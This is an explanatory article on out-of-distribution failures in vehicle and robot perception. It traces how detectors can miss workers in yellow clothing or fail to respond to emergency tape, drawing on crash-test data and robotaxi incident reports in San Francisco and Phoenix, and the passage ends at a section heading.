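# Out-of-distribution detection failures in machine perception, with workers in yellow and emergency tape as examples

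## How a perception system learns, and what it means to be outside its training data

The perception system of a robot or driverless car turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) into a list of objects and free space. It can miss a construction worker because nobody in its training images wore yellow, and it can treat a taped-off street as open because it never learned to report emergency tape. Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to detect such unfamiliar input while the machine is running, early enough for it to slow down, stop or ask for help. An object detector finds and names things, and a separate monitor raises an alarm when the input looks unfamiliar or the detector's output looks unreliable.

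### One camera frame through an object detector

An object detector is a learned model that outputs boxes, each with a class such as "person" and a confidence between 0 and 1. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a two-stage design that is still a good guide to the steps involved.

The frame enters the network as a grid of pixel values. Layers of small filters slide across it and compute features, which are numbers that respond to edges and textures and, deeper in the network, to larger shapes. Training determines these features, not engineers. A frame of 1000 by 600 pixels becomes a grid of roughly 60 by 40 positions, with a list of features at each.

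The network places nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three proportions, at every position, which makes about 20,000 candidates per frame. A small sub-network adjusts each box and scores it as object or background. Many candidates cover the same thing, so non-maximum suppression keeps the best-scoring box and deletes its near-duplicates. Ren and colleagues measured overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the area they jointly cover, and deleted any box whose overlap with a higher-scoring one exceeded 0.7. That left about 2,000 candidates, of which their detector kept at most 300 for the second stage. Some newer designs omit non-maximum suppression, but it remains the dominant choice, according to *Beyond Proposals* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

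In the second stage each surviving candidate receives one raw score z for every class, plus one for "background". The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k)), with the sum running over all classes k.

In an invented example, a candidate box surrounds a worker in a yellow vest, and the raw scores are 2.0 for person, 1.0 for traffic sign, −1.0 for car and 2.5 for background. Softmax turns these into about 0.33, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.54. Background has the highest score, so a detector that keeps only the winning class deletes the candidate. The rest of the vehicle's software then receives exactly what it would have received for an empty patch of road. *UADet* (2024), a paper on detecting unknown objects, describes this failure, in which the detector classifies the region around an unknown object as background and leaves the object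 out of its output.

Other detectors report any class whose confidence exceeds a cut-off, so whether they report the worker depends on where engineers set it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, computed a cut-off of 0.695 for a model that finds runways in images from landing aircraft. *Vision-Language Grounded Semantic Navigation for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) reports a cut-off of 0.28, chosen by trial, for an indoor robot. Confidences from different models are not on the same scale, so the higher cut-off is not necessarily stricter. Still, "person, 0.33" would pass the robot's cut-off but not the runway model's. The runway model belongs to the YOLO family of single-stage detectors, which skip the separate proposal step. Such detectors often have no background class, but a low score for every class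 has the same effect as labelling a region background.

Subtracting ten from all four raw scores in the example leaves the shares unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Weak evidence for every class can therefore produce the same confidence as strong evidence. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) warn against reading softmax values as the probability of being right, because the calculation assumes that the fixed list of classes covers everything the system could encounter. The system can treat an object outside the list as background, or assign it to a familiar class with high confidence, an error that Tang and colleagues also describe.

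### What training rewards

A detector learns from images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. The training procedure compares the model's output with these labels, computes a penalty (the loss) for each example, and adjusts the model's internal weights to lower the average:

average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(output for example i, label of example i).

In the first stage of the design by Ren and colleagues, a reference box counts as an object if it overlaps a labelled box by more than 0.7, and as background if it overlaps every labelled box by less than 0.3. Boxes in between do not affect the loss. The detector is therefore trained to treat anything the annotators left without a box as background. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) distinguishes these unlabelled objects, which the detector learns to suppress, from objects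 that never appear in the training images, which it has learned neither to detect nor to suppress. Emergency tape could belong to either group, depending on a developer's images and label list.

A good overall score is weak evidence about rare inputs because they barely affect the average. Suppose that 2 in every 10,000 people in a data set wear yellow, and that the detector misses all of them and 1% of everyone else. The overall miss rate is 0.9998 × 1% + 0.0002 × 100%, or about 1.02%, so the total failure on people in yellow raises it by only about 0.02 percentage points. If the test images come from the same collection drives as the training images, they may include nobody in yellow, in which case the failure would not affect the score at all.

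The usual loss also ignores how much harm an error could cause. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the car supplier Bosch, contrast it with risk as safety engineers define it, which is frequency multiplied by severity. Standard training weights every example equally, and the common cross-entropy loss does not distinguish between mistaking a person for road and mistaking a bus for a truck. Developers can give dangerous cases more weight or show them to the system more often, but only if somebody has thought of those cases and has images of them.

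### Out of distribution, and out of the design domain

The training distribution is the range of situations from which developers drew the training data, and how often each occurs. An input is out of distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training data in a way that matters to the task, because inputs like it were absent from that data or too rare.

The boundary of a system's training data is less sharp than the phrase "outside its training data" suggests. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of small photographs step by step and ran an image classifier on them. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, then fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness factor rose to 2, 3 and 4. These results don't mark a point where the photographs leave the training distribution. At factor 2, the classifier was clearly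 less accurate but still labeled four in five images correctly.

Engineers also specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, places) in which a system should work. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to show how this domain differs from the training distribution. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to have learned it. Training data can also fall outside the domain. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in their runway data set, about 64%, met the operating conditions they had specified.

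A worker in yellow on an ordinary city street would fall inside most such domains, since nobody lists permitted clothing. Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody could specify a domain down to the colours and textures that a camera-based detector depends on. The scene would therefore pass a check on position, weather and speed.

### New objects, new attributes, new combinations

People discussing driverless cars call many of these situations edge cases, usually implying that they are bizarre. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman uses the term for anything missing from or under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world. High-visibility vests are an edge case for a system whose developers kept their data-collection cars away from construction zones.

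A perception system can fail on an object that its training data covered. Hodge and colleagues describe a model that fails to learn a particular sign because the developers tuned its training for the best overall score. Koopman holds that any mistake by the vehicle, equipment defects aside, shows that it met an edge case. That claim is too strong to be useful for diagnosis, because an investigator has to determine from the data whether an error came from a gap in coverage or a fault in learning.

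The examples in Koopman's (2026) slides, *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, show that unfamiliarity takes different forms. An elephant on a US city street is a new class, for which the detector has no label. People dressed in yellow are a known class with a new attribute, and so is a standing pedestrian who travels at 20 miles per hour. Koopman's team found the weakness with yellow clothing in an early perception system.

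Koopman's essay compares a person resting a hand on a fixed signpost with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a portable pole. In the first scene, the car stops, lets the person cross if they intend to, and drives on. In the second, it must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The person, pole and sign may all be familiar to a detector, and it could detect them correctly in both scenes, but the car could still do the wrong thing because the right action depends on how the three relate.

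The research literature uses a coarser division, between semantic shift and covariate shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats data as a joint distribution over inputs X and labels Y. Semantic shift is a change in the labels, P(Y), such as when a new class appears. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X), while the set of labels stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) adds the condition that the right label for a given input, P(Y|X), must not change. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the examples of a bicycle, which is a semantic shift for a system without that category, and nightfall, which is a covariate shift.

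The elephant is a semantic shift on any of these definitions. The person in yellow is harder to classify. The correct label is still "person", so Yang and colleagues' definition makes this a covariate shift, but Dario and colleagues count new attributes of known classes as semantic shift, along with unusual interactions between objects. The distinction matters because, according to Yang and colleagues, mainstream OOD detection research focuses on new classes, and researchers mostly expect a model to handle covariate shift on its own. A monitor with excellent published results may therefore never have been tested on a known class with an unfamiliar appearance, so it is worth checking the test set before choosing one.

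### Between the clusters, beyond them, and in the tail

Koopman illustrates gaps in training data by imagining the examples as points on a plane, in two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. A road that is still damp after rain falls between the clusters. With no examples of damp roads, the model may treat it as fully dry or fully wet, more or less arbitrarily. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters, and the training data give no basis for any response. In both cases the obvious remedy is to collect data from the missing conditions.

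A dry road with spilled oil on it is a more awkward case because it belongs to the dry-weather driving that the data should represent, but none appeared during the collection drives. Koopman compares this with estimating lottery payouts from a million purchased tickets. The grand prize matters more than any other outcome, but at odds of 1 in 292,201,338, there is only about a 0.3% chance that a million tickets include it.

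Koopman expects open roads to have a heavy tail, meaning a very large number of situations, each improbable, whose combined risk is too large to ignore. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, each occurring once in 10 million miles on average. A vehicle would then meet one of them about every 1,000 miles. A million miles of data collection has only about a 10% chance of capturing any given kind, so roughly nine in ten of these encounters would involve a kind of situation absent from the data.

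The plane with its two clusters is an aid to intuition, as Koopman says, but it misleads in one respect, because a camera image has millions of dimensions rather than two. Guérin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in such spaces even ordinary test images almost never lie geometrically between training images. Distance from the training data therefore has to be measured in another space, usually that of the model's features, and the result depends on which features the model has learned.

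### A wrong detection and a silent monitor

The detector's failure to recognize the worker is a perception failure. If the monitor also raises no alarm, that is a separate monitoring failure with its own causes and remedies. Adding images of people in yellow to the training data may fix the detector without making the monitor any better at flagging the next unfamiliar thing. A better monitor doesn't improve detection, but the vehicle can slow down in response to its alarm.

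Dario and colleagues measured how often each combination occurred on 2,212 synthetic runway images. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if any box was missing or false. The first figure in each cell is for an OOD monitor that checked only the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. The second is for a monitor that also checked the aircraft's position and attitude and the detector's internal features.

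| | Monitor silent | Monitor raises alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector right** | Normal operation: 64.8% / 48.7% | False alarm: 15.0% / 31.1% |
| **Detector wrong** | Unnoticed failure: 16.1% / 10.5% | Caught failure: 4.1% / 9.7% |

The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The simple monitor caught about a fifth of those errors. The full set caught just under half, but it also raised an alarm on nearly a third of all images that needed none. These rates come from one small model and one synthetic data set, and they would be different on a road.

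Detecting unfamiliar input is also different from detecting a wrong output. Guérin and colleagues point out that models handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones, and they argue for judging monitors by the errors they catch. By that standard, if the detector draws a good box around a worker in yellow, an alarm about the strange clothing is a false alarm, even though a benchmark for OOD detection might count it as a success. A monitor that checks only for novelty is also unlikely to catch the error when the detector misses a pedestrian in a plain dark coat, because the training data contain thousands of such pedestrians.

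## Finding out why a worker in yellow was missed

### The source of the yellow-clothing finding

Koopman's example of the weakness with yellow clothing comes from Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh company he founded in 2014 with Michael Wagner, a fellow researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. The company's tool Hologram runs driving video through an object detector, runs it again after slightly blurring or sharpening it, and flags objects whose detections weaken or vanish. Several later accounts of the yellow-clothing failure disagree with one another about how the detector treated the yellow.

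The fullest account is in Ansys Advantage (2020), the magazine of an engineering-software company that sold a product built on Hologram. A detector that had repeatedly found pedestrians along a city street missed a worker at a construction site. The magazine's staff writers blame the worker's neon yellow vest, which had no reference in the training data. They don't name the detector or its developer, and they give no figures.

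Koopman gave a different version in a talk summarised by the US Transportation Research Board (TRB, 2023). He said people mostly don't wear yellow, so yellow "usually defaults to taxis". He was explaining that machine learning picks up correlations, such as people having something round on top and taxis being yellow rectangles. The summary doesn't link the remark to any test. In his 2026 essay, Koopman writes that the system treated anything yellow as a road sign, and a footnote adds that it had "apparently" not been trained in rain or in construction zones.

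These accounts may describe one failure or several, but the differences between them affect how the vehicle responds. If the detector outputs nothing, the planning software treats the road as clear. If it labels the worker "taxi", the software registers an obstacle but predicts the wrong movements for it. If it labels the worker "road sign", the software registers a fixed object and does not allow for the worker stepping off the kerb.

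The word "apparently" suggests that the team inferred the gap in the training data rather than counting examples. Hologram needs only video and a detector, so its users can find a weakness without seeing the training set. Analysts then supply the explanation by tagging the weak detections with conditions they suspect, such as glare or a cluttered background. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, showed some early failures at a NASA workshop. They included a missed cyclist, a person missed in front of a dark vehicle and another missed beside a light pole, but none involved clothing colour.

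Edge Case Research does not appear to have published any measurement of the yellow-clothing failure. No account gives a miss rate or compares the same worker in two colours. The engineering team's report that the failure happened is credible, but it can't show how common the failure was or that colour caused it.

### How a colour can outweigh a shape

An invented example shows why the explanation is plausible. Suppose the shape inside a candidate box favours "person" over everything else by 20 to 1. In the training data, yellow appears on 1 in 2,000 people and on 1 in 20 other objects, such as signs, taxis and diggers. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from the shape by the ratio of those two frequencies:

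odds of "person" = 20 × (1/2,000) ÷ (1/20) = 20 × 0.01 = 0.2

probability of "person" = 0.2 ÷ (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.17

If 1 in 20 of the people in the training data had worn yellow, the ratio would be 1, the odds would stay at 20 to 1, and the probability would be about 0.95. If 1 in 400 had worn yellow, the probability would be one half.

The raw scores that a neural network passes to the softmax function can behave much like this formula, although the network does not apply it explicitly. The formula also assumes that colour and shape are independent within each class. With two classes, odds of 20 to 1 for "person" correspond to a lead of 3.0 in raw score. Yellow subtracts 4.6, leaving −1.6, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.17 for "person".

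In this example, 0.17 is the correct probability for the mixture of objects in the training data, so nothing has malfunctioned. But when the vehicle enters a construction zone where, say, half the people wear yellow, yellow becomes evidence for "person" and the correct probability rises above 0.99.

The result also depends on the strength of the shape evidence. If the worker is close and fully visible, and the shape favours "person" by 2,000 to 1, the probability of "person" is still 0.95 after the same penalty for yellow. A detector with this weakness might miss workers who are distant or half hidden and find them only once they are near, perhaps too late to brake gently.

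*Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023) offers direct evidence that colour can change the label a detector gives an object. The researchers generated pictures of cars from text prompts, shrank and rotated them, and ran detectors on them. One detector labelled an orange Smart car on a lawn as a truck and a bus, and a pink coupé in a city was labelled as a bus. When the researchers changed the colour to black, both were labelled "car". The pictures had been reduced by factors of four and five, which would have weakened the evidence from shape. Because these cases came from a search for errors and involve vehicles, they show that the effect exists but not how often it would affect people.

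A model can also miss a person because it responds to their clothing instead. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an image classifier on 202,599 portraits of celebrities. The classifier labelled 94.4% of them "person", but it was wrong on 69% of the portraits of women in hats, often labelling them "artifact". The researchers think it probably treated the hat as the main object. They also point to the model's training data, where similar pictures of people are sometimes labelled "person" and sometimes given a more specific label.

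Yellow can help detection when the training data contain it. In *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning Classification for Color-Based Safety Vest Detection*, Seong, Son and Kim used fluorescent yellow-green and orange-red, which are generally considered the most distinctive sign of a worker in construction-site images, to find safety vests.

### What researchers have measured about clothing

The obvious experiment is to show a detector the same person in the same scene, wearing different colours, but few researchers seem to have run it. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) came close by filling a simulated town with one type of pedestrian at a time and varying the weather. The pedestrians wore similar clothes so that the study could compare skin tone and gender. These made little difference, but children were consistently harder to detect. The results raised the question of how clothing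 affects detection. The study had no data on the same person in different types and colours of clothing.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues tested models on two collections of real street images, BDD100k and Cityscapes, and found that clothing colour recurred among the groups of pedestrians on which the models performed poorly. This is a reason to investigate colour, but the people in those groups may also be farther away, in darker streets or more often behind parked cars.

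An earlier experiment shows that such a group can be misleading. In *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) trained a model on 7,394 simulated street images to label every pixel, and scored how well its output overlapped each pedestrian. Two of the simulator's pedestrian figures, numbers 9 and 23, scored far below the best four. The researchers then matched pedestrians of one figure with the most similar pedestrians of another in distance, visibility, size and position in the image, so that the main remaining difference was the figure itself.

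Figure 9 had scored 0.16 to 0.18 below the best four figures, on a scale from 0 to 1, but after matching the gap shrank to between −0.03 and 0.05. Figure 9 had appeared in harder situations, so more training images of it would probably not have helped. The gap for figure 23 grew slightly, from 0.18–0.20 to 0.22–0.24, which makes its appearance a likely cause of its low score.

The researchers left out every pedestrian the model had missed altogether, so they measured how well it outlined people it had at least partly found. This limits what the experiment can show about workers in yellow.

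Evidence from real work zones gives general support to the idea of a training gap. *ROADWork*, which introduces a data set of work-zone images, reports that leading models fail in work zones and that further training on its images raised detection performance by 32.2 points of average precision, a standard accuracy score. That gain covers everything in a work zone, so it doesn't isolate the effect of clothing.

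### The IIHS test of reflective clothing

News reports about cars that fail to detect high-visibility clothing often trace back to a test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. It is the best-documented test of its kind, but it did not use yellow fabric.

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. All three cars used forward-facing cameras, and two also had radar. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

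- a black sweatshirt and trousers
- the black trousers with a highly reflective running jacket
- the black outfit with reflective strips, 3 cm wide, on the limbs and major joints
- a white sweatshirt and trousers

The crosswalk was unlit, lit at 10 lux, or lit at the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends. The cars used low beams, except in one additional set of runs with high beams, no street lighting and the dummy in black. The table below, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), gives the average reduction in speed before impact for the low-beam runs. An average below 100% means the car hit the dummy in at least one run. In the high-beam runs, the average reduction was 40% for the Honda, 68% for the Mazda and 100% for the Subaru.

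| Car | Outfit | No road lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | Black | 0% | 9% | 39% |
| Honda CR-V | Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | White | 0% | 95% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Mazda CX-5 | Reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | White | 38% | 33% | 32% |
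| Subaru Forester | Black | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | Reflective jacket | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | Reflective strips | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | White | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs and the Mazda in 88% of its 59. The Subaru hit it once in 53 runs, when the dummy wore the strips under 10 lux. These percentages combine test conditions with different numbers of runs. Kidd and Spivey allowed up to three runs per condition, and stopped early if a car clearly wasn't responding or had almost stopped in two runs in a row. They ran no significance tests.

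The strongest result came from the Mazda at 20 lux. It shed 84% of its speed for the dummy in black clothes but did not slow when the same clothes had reflective strips. The Honda also did not slow for the strips without street lighting, but that is weak evidence about their effect because it did not slow for plain black clothes either. Reflective material sometimes helped the Mazda, which slowed more for the reflective jacket than for black clothes in the two darker conditions. The Honda never slowed for the jacket.

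IIHS does not know why the strips had this effect. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered the strips as separate pieces rather than as a complete human form. Roadworkers wear a similar pattern of strips, but on bright orange or yellow cloth, and the researchers leave open whether that background would preserve the person's outline.

Kidd and Spivey also suggest that the way organisations test cars may be a cause. IIHS's standard dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the rules for test dummies are meant to make them look like people to a car's sensors. Kidd and Spivey warn that such uniform targets may encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for them. The Honda had earned the second-highest rating, "advanced", in IIHS's own night-time evaluation.

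### Fluorescent cloth and reflective strips

A safety vest usually combines fluorescent cloth with retroreflective strips. The cloth absorbs ultraviolet and blue light and re-emits it as yellow-green or orange, which makes it unusually bright in daylight but much less so under headlights. The strips send light back towards its source. They look grey by day, but at night they can shine far more brightly than the rest of the body in the beams of an approaching car.

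The IIHS test examined reflective strips, not the colour of the cloth, which is what the yellow-clothing finding concerns. IIHS does not appear to have published a follow-up with real workwear. The nearest substitute is *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), for which the American Automobile Association (AAA) dressed a dummy in an outfit that meets the US Class 3 standard, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective strips. AAA drove four cars at the dummy at 25 mph, five times in each condition. The night runs used low beams and no street lighting. The table shows how many of the five runs ended without a collision.

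| Car | Day, standard clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

In daylight, which makes fluorescent colour most vivid, no car performed worse when the dummy wore the outfit. This is the best public evidence that current production systems can cope with fluorescent clothing, though it covers only four cars, one dummy and one simple scene. It does not contradict Koopman's finding, which concerned an early system with different training data.

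At night, the Accord warned and braked in three of five runs with standard clothing and in none with the high-visibility outfit. With so few runs, this could be chance. If clothing made no difference, all three responses would fall in the standard-clothing runs about one time in twelve. The Honda in the IIHS test, a different model, had also failed to respond to reflective clothing at night, which makes chance less likely. But AAA's outfit combined high-visibility cloth with reflective strips, so we can't tell from its test which of them caused the Accord's failure.

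Neither test can distinguish a training gap from a fault in the sensing or processing. With a training gap, the camera delivers a usable picture of the worker, but the detector fails because it was trained on too few similar ones. With a sensing or processing fault, the picture itself may be poor. Strips that reflect headlights can be brighter than the camera can record, and if the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, the rest of the body comes out dark. Software that resizes or compresses the image can remove more detail before the image reaches the detector.

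Lidar also has trouble with these strips. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), a thesis on orchard robots, describes a lidar that recorded strong reflections from the strips on a safety vest but often no distance to them, so the robot had to take the distance from the points around them. This doesn't explain the IIHS results, since Kidd and Spivey list only cameras and radar on those cars, but it could matter on a driverless vehicle that depends on lidar.

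The repair depends on the cause. More images of workers in yellow may close a training gap, but they can't restore detail that the camera never captured. The two causes can also overlap, because a detector might learn to recognise a person from bright strips alone if its training images included enough examples. Kidd and Spivey say the cause could be either inadequate hardware or algorithms too brittle to handle variations in a pedestrian's appearance.

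### An order for the diagnosis

When a vehicle misses a worker in yellow, its developer can narrow down the cause in five steps. The early steps take little work and can save the expense of collecting training images that would not help.

The developer should begin by replaying the raw sensor data through the software version running at the time. If the worker now appears in the output, the cause may be timing, dropped frames or an overloaded computer. If the miss repeats, the developer should find where in the software the worker disappeared. The detector may have produced a box with a confidence just below the cut-off, or non-maximum suppression may have deleted the box. A later stage may also have discarded a good detection. A failure to brake does not by itself show that the worker was missed. In AAA's daytime runs with standard clothing, the Tesla warned of a collision all five times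 but never applied its automatic brakes, and it hit the dummy twice.

The next thing to examine is the image that the detector received, after any change of exposure, size or compression. A recording from a separate dashboard camera can't replace it. If the strips have saturated the image, or if the worker's body is indistinguishable from the background, the most likely cause is the sensor or the processing. The background is also worth examining separately, because Koopman gives examples of people who were missed in front of a dark vehicle or beside a light pole.

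If the worker is clearly visible, the developer can edit the vest to blue or grey, leaving its brightness, folds and strips unchanged, and run the detector again. A rise in confidence from 0.17 to 0.95, as in the invented example, would strongly suggest that colour caused the miss. Because editing can itself disturb a detector, the test needs a control, such as changing the vest to blue and back to yellow. The developer can also paint a yellow vest onto a worker whom the detector finds reliably. The developer should repeat these tests over many frames, since a confidence near the cut-off can cross it for trivial reasons, and should record whether the detector classified the worker in yellow as background, a taxi or a sign.

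Lighting is harder to edit, because no software can recover detail from saturated pixels. For a miss at night, the developer has to restage the scene on a closed track, first under the original lighting and then with more or less light. In the IIHS tests, adding 10 lux took the Honda from not slowing at all for the dummy in white to shedding 95% of its speed. Four outfits would separate the effect of the fluorescent cloth from that of the reflective strips: plain dark clothing, fluorescent cloth without strips, strips on dark clothing, and the complete vest. IIHS did not test fluorescent cloth, and AAA tested it only with strips.

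The last step is to count similar examples in the training data. The count should include yellow objects that are not people, because the calculation above depends on the ratio between the two frequencies. It should also separate near workers from distant ones and day from night, because a thousand close-up images of vests in sunshine may do little to help the model detect a distant worker at dusk.

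Few data sets record clothing colour, so developers often use another model to label it, and its mistakes can hide a high miss rate. If a detector misses 60% of people in yellow and 6% of everyone else, but only half of the people labelled "yellow" really wear it, the measured miss rate for that group would be 33%. Gannamaneni and colleagues found the same effect in portraits of women in hats, where the error rate was 38% with automatic labels and 69% with human ones. To correct for it, they had people check 60 examples of each attribute.

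Even an accurate count of training examples is weak evidence unless recolouring has already shown that colour matters. In the simulated streets of Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, one of the best-recognised figures had far fewer training examples than figure 9. Outside investigators usually can't do this count, because developers rarely release their training data. They may be able to prove that a yellow vest makes a detector fail, but they could only infer that the training data lacked yellow vests.

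## Finding out why a vehicle drove through emergency tape

A driving system may have no label for emergency tape, although every system has one for people, including people in yellow vests. Even a car that detects the tape may drive through it, because a strip of plastic doesn't physically block the way. Public reports describe what the cars did in two incidents, in San Francisco in 2023 and Phoenix in 2026, but neither operator appears to have published the logs needed to determine why.

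### Two Cruise cars in San Francisco

On the evening of 21 March 2023, during a windstorm, two driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, drove up Clay Street in San Francisco. According to the fire department's report, quoted in the local news site Mission Local (2023), the cars went through caution tape strung across Hyde Street, and their rooftop equipment caught fallen overhead wires belonging to Muni, the city's transit system. They kept driving uphill until the tension in the wires stopped them at Leavenworth Street.

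The firefighter's report, which Mission Local had published that spring, described several failures. The cars needed to recognise a road closed by caution tape and sandwich boards, the folding signs that stand on the ground. One car also failed to recognise a heavy wire hanging in its path. It hit the wire, which carried no current, and dragged it for half a block without registering that it had done either.

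According to Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters*, some of the wires had snarled around the cars' rooftop lidar sensors. A wire there can block part of a lidar's view, which a check on the sensor's condition might have caught. Driving on with the wire attached therefore suggests a weakness in such checks, but it is little evidence of how the cars had handled the tape a few seconds earlier.

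Cruise told ABC7 News that "some of our cars briefly entered areas with downed trees or power lines". It said that some had driven out on their own and that it had sent teams to remove the rest. The company did not mention the tape.

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) and two other city bodies wrote to the state regulator that the cars "were unable to detect road closure tape". Their filing, SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023), cites no vehicle data for this. *Cruise Robotaxis Spotted Tangled In Caution Tape And Downed Wires* (Dnistran, 2023) repeats the same explanation from a Twitter user. Both sources inferred what the cars had sensed from what the cars did. The accounts also differ on how many cars became entangled, since the city reported one and the firefighter described two.

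If both cars drove through intact tape, that would suggest a repeatable fault, especially since Cruise's cars generally ran the same driving software, according to SFMTA. But the first car may have torn the tape down before the second arrived.

### The fire department's count

By 8 August 2023 the fire department had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with its work, four of them about events on 21 March. Mission Local (2023) reported in a second article that they covered "the past year and change", while the radio station KALW (2023) reported that they all came from the previous six months. The department's slides support the longer period. In *CPUC Status Conference*, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) counted about 50 written reports since the start of 2023, which leaves a handful from earlier.

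The total rose from 18 in the city's filing of 31 May to 39 in an SFist (2023) article of 23 June. Driverless operations were expanding at the time, and firefighters may also have become more diligent about reporting.

None of these figures is a count of tape failures. Most of the incidents Mission Local describes involve cars that blocked fire engines, ran over hoses or drove up to firefighters at work. SFist lists running through emergency tape among the 39 incidents but doesn't say how many times it happened. The city's filing adds a case in which a Cruise car drove through police tape into an active crime scene on 19 May. Nobody has reported how often driverless cars met tape and stopped correctly, so the failure rate is unknown.

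Nicholson and colleagues asked the companies for "better perception of caution tape, cones & wires" and for faster creation of exclusion zones around emergencies. The first request presumes that the cars failed to perceive the tape, which the public evidence doesn't establish.

### A Waymo car in Phoenix

On the night of Friday 20 November 2026, Phoenix police were investigating a crash that had seriously injured two people when a driverless car from the robotaxi company Waymo entered the scene. The local television station reported that the car crossed police tape into a blocked intersection and that an officer called Waymo's support line to have it guided out. These details appear in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo drives through police scene* (2026) and Christiansen's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* (2026).

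Focal News' *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026) gives two versions of what happened. In one, which the site attributes to video and police statements, the car drove through the yellow tape and got stuck in the intersection.

In Waymo's version, the empty car was trying to turn right when it encountered a police SUV and stopped. While the car was stopped, an officer strung tape from a traffic pole to the SUV's rear bumper. The tape later came off the bumper and fell to the road in front of the car, which inched forward. The officer stepped in front of the car and signalled it to stop, and it did. After the officer spoke to Waymo's support staff, the car backed up and left by another street.

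The two versions describe different errors. A car that drives through hanging tape has ignored a barrier, but one that creeps forward after the tape has fallen may have responded to the barrier and then treated the closure as over. The versions also place the event two blocks apart, near 17th Avenue in one and at 19th Avenue in the other.

The video may not resolve the disagreement. According to Christiansen's headline, it shows the car crossing the tape, but Cedar News' *Waymo Drives Into Arizona Crash Scene* (2026) reports that the crossing happened before the recording began. If so, the video shows only the officer dealing with the car and the car leaving. Police body camera footage and the car's own recordings would be better evidence.

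### Four causes that look alike from the pavement

An investigator should first establish whether a person or the software was driving. In April 2026 a Waymo car broke through police tape at a stabbing scene in Harlesden, London. According to the OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Taxi Disrupts London Crime Scene During Testing* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, a person was driving. The incident is therefore not evidence of how the software handles tape.

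If the software was in control, there are four possible causes. They look identical to a bystander but leave different traces in the records from the sensors, the perception system and the planner (the software that chooses the vehicle's path).

| Cause | Raw sensor data | Perception output | Planner's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors did not register the tape | No visible tape and few or no lidar points on it | Free road | A path across an apparently empty road |
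| The sensors registered it, but the detector had no label for it | Tape visible | Free road, or an unnamed object | A path across free road, or past an object of unknown importance |
| The system labelled it but treated it as passable | Tape visible | Tape in the object list | Little or no penalty for crossing it |
| The system marked the road as closed, but the planner overruled this | Tape visible | Tape in the object list, road marked closed | A stopping path considered and rejected, or an instruction to proceed |

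Only the first two are perception failures. In the other two, the perception system worked correctly, so more training images of tape would not change what the vehicle does.

The timing of each entry also matters, because a system may label the tape correctly and mark the road as closed too late for the car to stop. The log would then show hard braking before the tape, which none of the four causes would produce.

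### How large the tape looks

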